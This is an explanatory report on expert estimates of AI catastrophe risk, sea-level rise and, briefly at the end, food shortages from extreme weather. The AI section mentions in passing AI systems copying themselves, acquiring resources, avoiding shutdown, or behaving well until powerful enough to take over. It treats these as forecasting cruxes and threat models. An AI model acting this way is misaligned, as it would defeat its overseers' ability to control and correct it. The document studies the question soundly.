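Researchers can't estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, so they ask specialists for probabilities, a method called expert elicitation. The answers vary widely, even within a single study, where one group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and another put it at 0.12%. Some of the best-known figures also cover disasters no costlier than a bad hurricane, so they aren't estimates of the chance that AI ends humanity.

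### Eighteen possible catastrophes in five years

The survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland gives the highest figures for the near future. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can change their answers after reading one another's anonymous answers and reasons. For each risk, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

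On average, the specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as before. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. When the specialists assumed instead that everyone took affordable precautions, five risks stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power, were each at 11%.

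Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the overall chance of a catastrophe, and these percentages can't simply be combined to get it. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. But one AI-assisted attack could count as several of these risks, and if the same few events caused all 18, the overall chance would be little higher than the largest single percentage.

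Hurricanes other than Katrina have also cost more than $100 billion, the study's financial threshold for a catastrophe. The US government estimates that Hurricane Harvey cost about $125 billion in 2017 and Hurricane Ian about $113 billion in 2022, and that each killed fewer than 200 people. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output.

The alternative threshold of a million deaths is far higher than the financial threshold of $100 billion. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths would equal a loss of over $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds, which also cover harms such as damage to privacy and democracy, may not be equivalent, and that an expert may have thought mainly about whichever harm was easiest to picture. They originally set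 the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. Even with the higher threshold, an expert who added up losses over the whole five years could call fraud catastrophic if it cost $20 billion a year.

A 12% chance of catastrophe from environmental harm is almost no evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. Many of the 24 risks, including fraud, false information and lost jobs, come from how people use AI, so the study is at least as relevant to the warning about adoption as to the warning about trajectory.

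### What AI researchers answer

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. In the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

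The mean is higher than the median because a few very large answers raise it. If five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 19%. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 80%, the mean would drop to 7% and the median would still be 5%.

The median can mislead too. People like round numbers and few answer 6% or 7%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. It made that jump between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

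Wording also makes a large difference. In 2023, some researchers estimated the chance of human extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advances, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the chance of this happening because people fail to control AI, and their median was 10%, although the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not give the same odds for the automation of every occupation until 2098. The two questions sound similar, and AI Impacts does not know why the answers are 56 years apart.

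Even professionals can misread experts' answers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, reported in *Introducing LEAP* that its average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the best description of events. The institute later corrected its account.

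The answer format may affect estimates of very small risks more than anything else. The same institute asked some members of the public for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, and asked others for odds of one in some number, alongside examples of rare events. The median estimate was a few per cent in the first group and less than one in a million in the second.

AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses and received answers from about 10% of them. Of the 1,489 people who answered one of the questions about extinction, 51% put the chance at 10% or more. They number roughly 760 researchers, or about 4% of the addresses. The people who didn't reply may be just as worried, or they may not take the subject seriously. AI Impacts also thinks its sample contains too few employees of the frontier companies, which now publish less. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in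 AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underestimate how robust the method is, partly because earlier reports described it too briefly.

Researchers rarely bring up extinction unprompted. In another study, with more than 4,000 participants, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. A person can still put the risk at 10% while worrying more about deepfakes from day to day.

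### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get more considered answers than a questionnaire can provide. It recruited 89 superforecasters, who have a proven record on short-range questions, and 80 specialists in various risks. They worked in teams for months, wrote down their reasons and tried to convince one another. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

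The AI experts' median estimates were a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. Both groups' estimates changed little after discussion.

The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people. Covid-19, with about 7 million confirmed deaths, passed the Delphi study's threshold of a million but reached less than 1% of the tournament's. The difference in thresholds explains much of why the Delphi panel put the probability of a catastrophe from a single risk by 2030 at 21.5%, while the tournament's AI experts put it at 0.35% for all AI risks combined.

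Nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers instead paid for persuasive arguments, correct forecasts of smaller events such as a limited nuclear exchange, and correct guesses of what other participants would say. Paying for guesses about other participants works only if the group as a whole is roughly right, because otherwise the prize goes to whoever best predicts the group's mistake.

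In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked nearly the same question of a standing panel, described in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, gives the new medians.

| Median chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
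| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts seem much less worried about the long run than those of 2022, but the institute recruited the two groups separately, so nobody may have changed their mind. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 is still only one in a thousand, but it rose tenfold even though almost half of the forecast period had already passed.

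Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that slower progress would make AI considerably safer. When the institute told experts and superforecasters to assume rapid progress, both groups roughly doubled their estimates. This supports the warning about rapid progress, to the extent that their judgement counts as evidence.

### Why months of argument changed so little

The institute then tried to find out what caused the disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes a debate among 22 people. The concerned side, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

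Together they looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk. One was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But neither side changed its views much during the debate, and the researchers estimated that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point on average.

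The two sides agreed far more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how fast things will happen.

### Who had predicted AI progress better?

By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's short-range forecasts. That July, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025 and the specialists 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on several standard tests, and the superforecasters were further off.

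Most of the 46 biosecurity experts in a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute also underestimated AI's progress. They hadn't expected it to reach one critical level of ability before 2030, but it already had. The experts and 22 top forecasters judged that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely.

The specialists in the tournament were therefore less wrong about AI than the superforecasters. But across all the questions that could be scored by then, neither group was clearly more accurate, and the institute found no clear link between how accurate people's forecasts were and how much they worried about extinction.

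These misses are a good reason to raise the lowest estimates a little. In 2022 the superforecasters said they would more than quadruple their figure for extinction if they knew that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. But four times 0.38% is about 1.5%, still only half the experts' figure. And misjudging when an AI would win a medal doesn't necessarily mean the superforecasters are wrong about the risk of extinction.

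### The people who answer

Survey results depend on who takes part. Before a public event on AI and existential risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from AI Impacts, and their mean answer was 50.5%. That is about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend. The Delphi study has a milder form of the same problem. Saeri and colleagues directly invited 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey, and recruited the other participants through public self-nomination and professional networks. They acknowledge that these volunteers may worry more about AI than other experts do.

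Quoting individuals makes the selection bias even stronger. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews that Palisade Research held with current and former employees of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called this absurdly high. Palisade says the interviewees are not representative.

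Estimates also change as people repeat them. In September Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade". The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the timeframe to "this decade", which leaves about four years instead of ten.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their 10% figure matches the latest human median but adds little evidence, because the models learned from text that people wrote, including a great deal about p(doom).

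The main surveys all predate the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and some specialists have become much more alarmed since. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months AI will cause either a disaster that kills very large numbers of people or the overthrow of the government. The article calls such a short timescale an outlier even among people who fear AI. As an example of how small this community is, it notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, whom it also quotes.

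In October, a newer poll by the news site Cybernews asked a slightly wider group of 103 researchers whether AI that improves itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found this very plausible and 33% somewhat plausible. Nearly half also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Because "plausible" and Christiano's "reasonable chance" can't be turned into numbers, nobody can say how far opinion has moved since the spring.

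### How much weight can the numbers bear?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and republished in October 2026, they argue that the estimates don't come from a validated method. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire because many similar houses have burned down, and an engineer can calculate from physics when a bridge will fail. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no tested theory, so forecasters rely on intuition. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government should explain to people why it is restricting their freedom, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't an adequate explanation.

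They do not reject forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. Geoffrey Hinton partly agrees. He recently called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

The estimates are imprecise, as critics say. But a government can't avoid judging the risk, because leaving frontier models alone also relies on a guess that the danger is small. It is better to make that guess openly and defend it with evidence about what AI systems can do and how they behave. The survey figures are then useful mainly as a record of what informed people believe after looking at such evidence.

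Both experts and superforecasters on the 2026 panel put the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 above 2%. Serious concern about the danger is therefore not limited to a fringe, though most experts think such a catastrophe is unlikely.

We can't tell from these figures whether the true risk is nearer 1% or 10%, and averaging more opinions would help only to a limited extent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

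### What would test the estimates sooner?

No one would survive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, and most people alive today will die before forecasts for 2100 can be checked. The organisers of the 2022 tournament therefore plan to compare forecasters' accuracy over different periods, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. If the people who did best on questions for 2024 also do best on questions for 2030, their forecasts for 2050 will deserve more trust.

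*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a quicker approach involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous. AI programs forecast AI disasters of many sizes, from a thousand deaths or the loss of a billion pounds up to the death of a tenth of humanity. The small disasters should happen first and might provide evidence about the large ones. The programs currently estimate the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

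Estimating the risk of large disasters from small ones requires an assumption about how much rarer disasters become as death tolls rise. If they become three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, disasters that kill a billion people are about 700 times rarer than those that kill a thousand, but if they become five times rarer, the ratio is nearly 16,000. There might also be no small disasters before an AI takeover, if the system behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over.

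AI forecasting programs deserve some trust. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised programs now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year ago they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a policy would change an outcome, and researchers are still testing whether they have caught up. A government that wants to know whether slowing AI down would prevent deaths is asking a conditional question.

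The Delphi study's estimates will be the easiest to check. Its panel gave eighteen risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe by the autumn of 2030. That implies about two catastrophes on average, counting an event twice if it falls under two headings. If none has happened by then, the panel was probably too gloomy, although the risks may be so closely linked that they tend to occur together or not at all.

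Years without a disaster will do much less to settle the argument about extinction. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of an enormous AI disaster next year and another gives 0.1%. A year without one is 90% likely if the first person is right and 99.9% likely if the second is, so it should hardly sway anyone who was undecided. A disaster would be a hundred times more likely if the first person were right, but that evidence would come too late to serve as a warning. Both sides would learn more from milder events if they agreed beforehand on what those events would mean. One such event would be agents copying themselves out of a company's computers and continuing to run elsewhere, which the agents at OpenAI did not do in July.

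## How much harm will sea-level rise do?

Sea-level rise is much easier to forecast than an AI catastrophe, because people have measured it for more than a century and understand its main causes. The sea rose by about 20 cm between 1901 and 2018, and under current climate policies it will probably rise by roughly another half metre by 2100. The harm will depend mostly on how well people protect their coasts or how early they leave them. The range of possible outcomes is much wider after 2100, because nobody knows how quickly the ice sheets will shrink.

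### Why the sea is rising

Water expands as it warms, and the ocean absorbs about 90% of the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. Between 2006 and 2018, this expansion raised the sea by about 1.4 mm a year. Melting glaciers and ice sheets added about 1.6 mm a year (Stokes, Bamber and colleagues, 2025, *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*). Most of the rest came from changes in water storage on land, such as people pumping up groundwater that eventually runs into the sea.

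If every mountain glacier melted, the sea would rise by only about 32 cm. Greenland holds enough ice to raise it by 7.4 m, West Antarctica by 5.3 m and East Antarctica by 52.2 m. Together the ice sheets lost about 105 billion tonnes of ice a year in the mid-1990s and 372 billion tonnes a year between 2016 and 2020. They now add more water to the sea than the mountain glaciers do.

Scientists can calculate fairly well how much seawater expands as it warms, and glaciers hold too little ice to make sea-level forecasts badly wrong. An ice sheet is harder to predict because its retreat can speed itself up. As the surface melts, it sinks to a lower altitude, where the air is warmer, and so melts faster. In West Antarctica, much of the ice also rests on ground that is below sea level and gets deeper inland. When warm seawater drives the edge of the ice back, the new edge stands in deeper water,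 where the ice is thicker and more of it flows out to sea.

In a third, more controversial process, tall ice cliffs might collapse one after another if they lost the floating ice shelves that hold them back. Nobody has found evidence that this is happening now, and one recent study suggests it might not happen this century, but including it helps models reproduce the high sea levels of past warm periods.

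Ice-sheet loss is hard to predict because few models reproduce the rapid losses of recent decades, and systematic satellite records go back only to 1992, while ice can take centuries to respond to warming. More snow may also fall on Antarctica as the air warms, replacing some of the lost ice. In several models run with very high emissions, Antarctica's effect on sea level by 2100 ranged from a fall of 7.6 cm to a rise of 30 cm.

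### How fast it is rising now

The sea rose by 4.75 mm a year from 2012 to 2025, compared with 2.65 mm a year from 1993 to 2011, according to *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency. A few months earlier, the agency's *2025 set to be second or third warmest year on record* (2025) gave rates of 2.1 mm a year for 1993–2002 and 4.1 mm a year for 2016–2025.

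The rates differ because a few unusual years can skew the trend in a short record. In 2010 and 2011, for example, heavy rain moved so much water onto land that the sea fell by about 5 mm. This lowers the rate for the period ending in 2011 and probably raises the rate for the next period a little. Both comparisons still show a large acceleration.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2025, when the sea rose by only 0.8 mm, after 5.9 mm in 2024 (NASA, 2026). A mild La Niña, the phase of a natural cycle in which the eastern Pacific cools, had brought extra rain to the Amazon basin. NASA expected that water to reach the ocean within a year and the rapid rise to return. It puts the long-term trend at about 4.4 mm a year now, more than double the rate in 1993.

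Not everyone accepts that the rise is accelerating. In *A Global Perspective on Local Sea Level Changes* (2025), Voortman and De Vos argued that most individual tide gauges show no statistically significant acceleration. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2025) dismissed the paper. Winds, tides and sinking ground can make a real acceleration hard to detect at any one harbour. Satellites average out much of this noise because they measure most of the ocean.

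### How high by 2050, 2100 and 2300?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published its latest full projections in 2021. The table combines figures from its *Summary for Policymakers* and its longer chapter, *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change* (2021). It shows the likely sea-level rise in metres above the 1995–2014 average. Roughly 8 cm of that rise has already happened.

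| Emissions | By 2050 | By 2100 | By 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.15–0.23 | 0.28–0.55 | 0.37–0.86 |
| Low | 0.16–0.25 | 0.32–0.62 | 0.46–0.99 |
| Intermediate | 0.17–0.26 | 0.44–0.76 | 0.66–1.33 |
| Very high | 0.20–0.29 | 0.63–1.01 | 0.98–1.88 |

Cutting emissions reduces sea-level rise by only a few centimetres by 2050, but by far more later. Scientists now expect about 2.6°C of warming under current policies, which is closest to the intermediate emissions path.

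"Likely" here means a chance of at least two in three, so the true rise has up to a one-in-three chance of falling outside a likely range. It could exceed the range by much more than it could fall short, because a collapsing ice sheet would add far more water than a stable one would save. If emissions are very high, the IPCC cannot rule out a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150. Ice specialists in one survey also included 2 m by 2100 in their 90% range for high emissions, which implies that they gave it a chance of about 5% or more.

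These extremes depend heavily on emissions. In an IPCC table reproduced by the Hong Kong Observatory, including poorly understood ice processes raises the upper end of the range for 2100 from 1.01 m to 1.60 m under very high emissions, but only from 0.76 m to 0.88 m under intermediate emissions. A rise of nearly 2 m this century would probably require both much more warming than current policies imply and a large contribution from these ice processes.

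The IPCC projects that sea level will rise 0.3–3.1 m by 2300 with low emissions and 1.7–6.8 m with very high emissions, and it could not rule out more than 15 m with very high emissions. It has low confidence in all of these figures. Even with low emissions, the effects could range from a nuisance to the loss of many coastal cities, so a government that fully accepts these projections still does not know what its coast will look like in 2300.

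### Why the rise won't stop when warming does

Sea level will keep rising long after the air stops warming. The ice sheets formed in a colder climate and need centuries or millennia to adjust to this one, so they will go on melting even if temperatures rise no further. Heat also takes centuries to spread into the deep ocean, and the water will expand as it warms.

To a first approximation, the temperature determines how fast the sea rises rather than where it stops, which is why the sea would keep rising even if the temperature held steady. One estimate is that each degree of warming above pre-industrial levels adds about 53 cm per century. At today's warming of around 1.4°C, that would be about 7 mm a year, well above the measured rate, so the estimate is too crude for planning a sea wall.

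The IPCC expects the sea to rise over the next 2,000 years by about 2 to 3 m if warming stops at 1.5°C, 2 to 6 m at 2°C and 19 to 22 m at 5°C. It has low confidence in these figures too, though they are consistent with the geological record. About 125,000 years ago, when the world was 0.5°C to 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, the sea was probably 5 to 10 m higher than today. Two newer studies of the Bahamas estimate that it was only 1 to 4 m higher.

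Stokes and colleagues argue that 1.5°C of warming, the ideal limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement and one many people consider safe, is too high for the ice sheets. They think even 1.2°C would probably cause several metres of sea-level rise over the coming centuries if it lasted, and that the safe limit is closer to 1°C, or even lower. They reviewed existing research rather than producing a new forecast. Part of their case is that scientists keep lowering their estimates of how much warming the ice sheets can withstand. For Greenland, the best estimate fell from 3.1°C to 1.6°C and then to 1.5°C.

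Other studies give somewhat more reason for hope. *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* used two ice-sheet models and put that threshold between 1.7°C and 2.3°C of warming. In these models, the world could pass the threshold and still save much of the ice if warming fell back below 1.5°C within a few centuries, although the sea might temporarily rise by up to several metres. In parts of West Antarctica, the ground rises as the ice above it gets lighter, which could slow ice loss by up to 40% if emissions are low.

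The models also disagree about speed. If the climate stays roughly as it is today, one model that includes collapsing ice cliffs projects that Antarctica will add 1.34 m to sea level by 2500, while another projects about 1 m by 3000. (Robert DeConto, who led the work on the faster model, is one of Stokes's co-authors.) The case that 1.5°C of warming commits the world to a large rise is therefore strong, but it is still unclear whether the worst will come in two centuries or ten, and people could adapt to the slower rise far more easily.

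Stokes and colleagues cite an estimate that every five years of delay in reaching peak carbon dioxide emissions adds about 20 cm to sea level in 2300.

### How rare floods become common

Storms will flood a street more often long before the sea covers it permanently. On many coasts, each increase in flood height by a fixed amount, called the scale parameter, makes extreme floods rarer by the same factor. If the scale parameter is 10 cm, a flood that reaches 10 cm higher is about 2.7 times rarer.

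Now suppose that the average sea level rises by 0.3 m. A storm surge can then reach the old mark even if it is 0.3 m smaller than before, and surges of that size are much more common. The frequency of floods at the old mark is multiplied by

exp(rise / scale parameter) = exp(0.3 / 0.1) = exp(3) ≈ 20

The water now reaches its former once-in-100-years level about once every five years. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one such flood rises from about 26% to almost 100%. Under the IPCC's intermediate scenario, the central estimate of sea-level rise passes 0.3 m in the 2060s.

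The calculation assumes that storms and tides stay the same and that nobody raises the defences. Stronger storms would make floods even more frequent. The result also depends heavily on the coast. With a scale parameter of 0.2 m, which suits a place with more violent storm surges, the same rise makes the flood only about 4.5 times as common, or once in 22 years. With 0.05 m, the flood becomes 400 times as common and happens about four times a year.

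Calm coasts typically have a low scale parameter, and people there have had little reason to build high walls. In 2019 the IPCC projected that by 2050 floods that used to come once a century would come every year in many places, especially in the tropics. A city on the North Sea, by contrast, already has defences against surges of several metres.

### How many people are exposed?

About one person in nine lives on land less than 10 m above the sea. The sea will not reach most of their homes this century, so it is more useful to know how many people live less than about a metre above it. Estimating that number requires the heights of both the land and the sea, and researchers have made large mistakes with each.

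Older maps made many coasts look higher than they are because satellites often measure the tops of trees and roofs rather than the ground. *New elevation data triple estimates of global vulnerability to sea-level rise* used a corrected map and found that about 110 million people already live below the high-tide line, many of them behind levees or other defences. An early version of the same map was overcorrected and wrongly placed half of Vietnam's Mekong Delta well below today's sea level.

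The second problem was the height of the sea. In *Sea level much higher than assumed in most coastal hazard assessments*, Seeger and Minderhoud (2026) examined 385 studies and concluded that more than 99% had handled sea level inadequately. Most had taken it from a geoid, a model of where the sea surface would lie if only gravity and the Earth's rotation shaped it. But currents, winds, temperature and salt also raise or lower the real surface, and gravity data are poor in many regions. Measured sea level is on average about 0.3 m higher than the studies assumed, and about 1 m higher in South-East Asia.

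This means that many people live closer to sea level than researchers thought, not that the sea has risen any faster. Using measured sea levels, a rise of 1 m would put 77 to 132 million people below average sea level, compared with 34 to 49 million using the usual method. Seeger and Minderhoud describe the difference as 48–68%, which is a share of the corrected number. The corrected number is roughly two to three times the old one, and it includes 22 to 35 million people who already live below sea level.

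Some specialists think the two researchers overstate this. Gonéri Le Cozannet of the French geological survey said they were "exaggerating the implications for impact studies a bit", according to Manila Bulletin's *The sea is higher than we thought* (2026). Robert Kopp of Rutgers University noted that most local planners know their own coast. Minderhoud agrees this is true in Vietnam. The correction therefore matters most for global totals, including some in IPCC reports, and for poor countries without good surveys.

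People can live safely below sea level behind dikes, as millions do in the Netherlands, where about a quarter of the land is below sea level. None of these totals accounts for such protection or for future population growth. Sinking land matters too, because in many Asian deltas pumping groundwater lowers the ground faster than the ocean rises.

### Money, land and lives

The most alarming estimates of financial damage assume that nobody adapts. One such estimate, which Stokes and colleagues call conservative, is that a 20 cm rise by 2050 would cause average flood losses of $1 trillion or more a year in the world's 136 largest coastal cities.

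That estimate comes from *Future flood losses in major coastal cities* (2013) by Stéphane Hallegatte and colleagues. They also calculated that losses would be $60–63 billion a year if the cities improved their defences just enough to keep floods as rare as before. About $52 billion of this would occur even without sea-level rise or sinking land, because the cities will be larger and richer. Sea-level rise and sinking land would therefore add perhaps $10 billion a year, plus the cost of the defences.

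The pattern is similar for the whole world over the century. In *Coastal flood damage and adaptation costs under 21st century sea-level rise* (2014), Jochen Hinkel and colleagues estimated that without adaptation, floods would destroy between 0.3% and 9.3% of global output each year by 2100. Dikes would cost $12–71 billion a year and prevent most of the damage. These calculations assume that governments will build every worthwhile dike on time, but governments do not always do so. In New Orleans, the levees failed during Hurricane Katrina, although engineers had known for years that the city was at risk.

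Adaptation also protects some places better than others. Each kilometre of sea wall around Shanghai protects millions of people and their property, but along a thinly populated delta it may cost more than everything behind it is worth, so people there are more likely to lose their land. A rise of 1 m would put another 290,000 to 470,000 square kilometres below average sea level, roughly the area of Italy at the low end and Sweden at the high end. Salt water would spoil some of the remaining farmland well before the sea covered it.

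How many people would have to move depends on how fast the sea rises as well as how far. London's Thames Barrier opened about 30 years after the 1953 flood that prompted it. At the present rate, the sea rises about 13 cm in 30 years, which engineers can allow for. At 15 mm a year, it would rise 45 cm in that time, and a barrier could be nearly out of date when it opened. The IPCC considers 10 to 20 mm a year fast enough to make such long projects difficult, and the rate could pass 10 mm by about 2100 if the recent acceleration continues. Over several centuries, a rise of many metres would displace hundreds of millions of people.

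Deaths are the hardest part of the harm to predict. The average sea level rises too slowly to drown anyone, but people die when a storm pushes the higher water inland. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. In 2020 Cyclone Amphan killed about 130 people in Bangladesh and India, after the authorities had moved more than two million people to shelters. The storms differed, but warnings and shelters clearly saved many lives. Higher seas will make such storms more dangerous, yet the death toll could still fall if poor countries keep improving their defences. It could also be very large if a single dike protecting a crowded city failed at night.

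### Low-lying island states

Tuvalu, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands and the Maldives consist almost entirely of coral islands, most of which rise only a few metres above the sea, so their people have no higher ground to move to within their own country. Belize had room to put its capital inland, but its largest city would flood if the sea rose 1 m, according to Durham University's *1.5°C target too high for polar ice sheets and sea level rise*.

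Coral islands can grow even as the sea rises, because waves pile sand and broken coral onto them. Paul Kench and colleagues compared aerial and satellite pictures of Tuvalu from 1971 to 2014 and found that its total land area had grown by 2.9%, even though the sea there had risen about twice as fast as the global average. But an island that keeps its area can still become uninhabitable if waves wash over it every year, because salt gets into the thin layer of fresh groundwater that people drink and use for their crops. Curt Storlazzi and colleagues (2018) calculated that this could happen on most atolls by the middle of this century.

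The governments are building higher ground where they can afford to. The Maldives has built an island, Hulhumalé, about 2 m above sea level, and Tuvalu has added several hectares of raised land to its main atoll. Since 2024, a treaty has allowed up to 280 Tuvaluans a year to settle in Australia. More than 8,000 people, out of a population of about 11,000, entered the first ballot or were included in a relative's application. Not all of them intend to leave for good. At 280 people a year, it would take about 40 years for the whole population to move.

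The International Court of Justice advised in July 2025 that a state that loses its territory to the sea does not necessarily cease to be a state. Tuvalu could therefore keep its seat at the United Nations, and perhaps the fishing rights that provide much of its income, even if nobody could live there.

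## How likely is a global food shortage caused by extreme weather?

Extreme weather will probably damage harvests in several breadbaskets in the same year within the next few decades, which would sharply raise food prices worldwide. A global shortage, with too little food for everyone on Earth, is much less likely. Farmers are harvesting about 3 billion tonnes of cereals this year, or roughly a kilogram per person per day, and a kilogram of grain contains more calories than most adults need. People mostly go hungry because they cannot afford food or because war cuts off their supply, and a bad harvest makes food less affordable for those who buy it.

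### Hunger today

One of the UN's two measures of hunger is chronic hunger, which means that a person's usual diet provides too little energy for a normal, active life. About 645 million people, or 7.8% of humanity, were chronically hungry in 2025, down from 8.6% in 2022, according to the UN's latest annual report on food security (UN News, 2026). The chief economist of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) said in a briefing, according to the UN's transcript, that the true number could be anywhere from 608 to 696 million. The fall of 14 million since 2024 is small compared with that range, but hunger has now fallen three years in a row. Most of the progress was in Asia and Latin America, and Africa now has more hungry people than any other continent, about 309 million.

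Acute food insecurity is an emergency in which people skip meals or sell their tools and animals to eat. It affected 266 million people in 2025, nearly 23% of the population analysed, according to PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026). That share has doubled in a decade. The two measures can move in opposite directions because the first covers ordinary diets everywhere and the second covers only countries in crisis.

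The Food Security Portal gives the main causes of these crises:

| Main cause in 2025 | Countries | People in acute food insecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 19 | 147.4 million |
| Extreme weather | 16 | 87.5 million |
| Economic shocks | 12 | 29.8 million |

Weather was therefore the main cause for about a third of these people. But the count assigns each country to a single cause, so a Sudanese farmer who loses her crop to drought is counted under conflict. In 2018 conflict was the main cause for only 73.9 million people, according to Down To Earth's *More than 266 million people face acute food insecurity, conflict main driver*. The growth in conflict since then has made weather relatively less important.

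The table has no row for ordinary poverty because it is a lasting condition rather than a shock. Nearly one in three people cannot afford a healthy diet, according to UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026), and poor households are least able to absorb any of the three shocks.

### The strongest El Niño since 1950

El Niño is the warm phase of the Pacific cycle that also produces La Niña. It tends to bring drought to southern Africa, Central America, Australia and much of southern Asia, and heavy rain to parts of the Americas and East Africa. On 3 December 2026 the WMO called the current El Niño the strongest since modern records began in 1950 and gave it about an 80% chance of lasting into spring, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). The agency expects the central equatorial Pacific to be 3.7°C warmer than normal from December to February.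 The difference was 2.6°C at the peak of the very strong El Niño of 2015–16, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Wyszło poza skalę. "To El Nino będzie powodować cierpienie. Już je powoduje* (2026).

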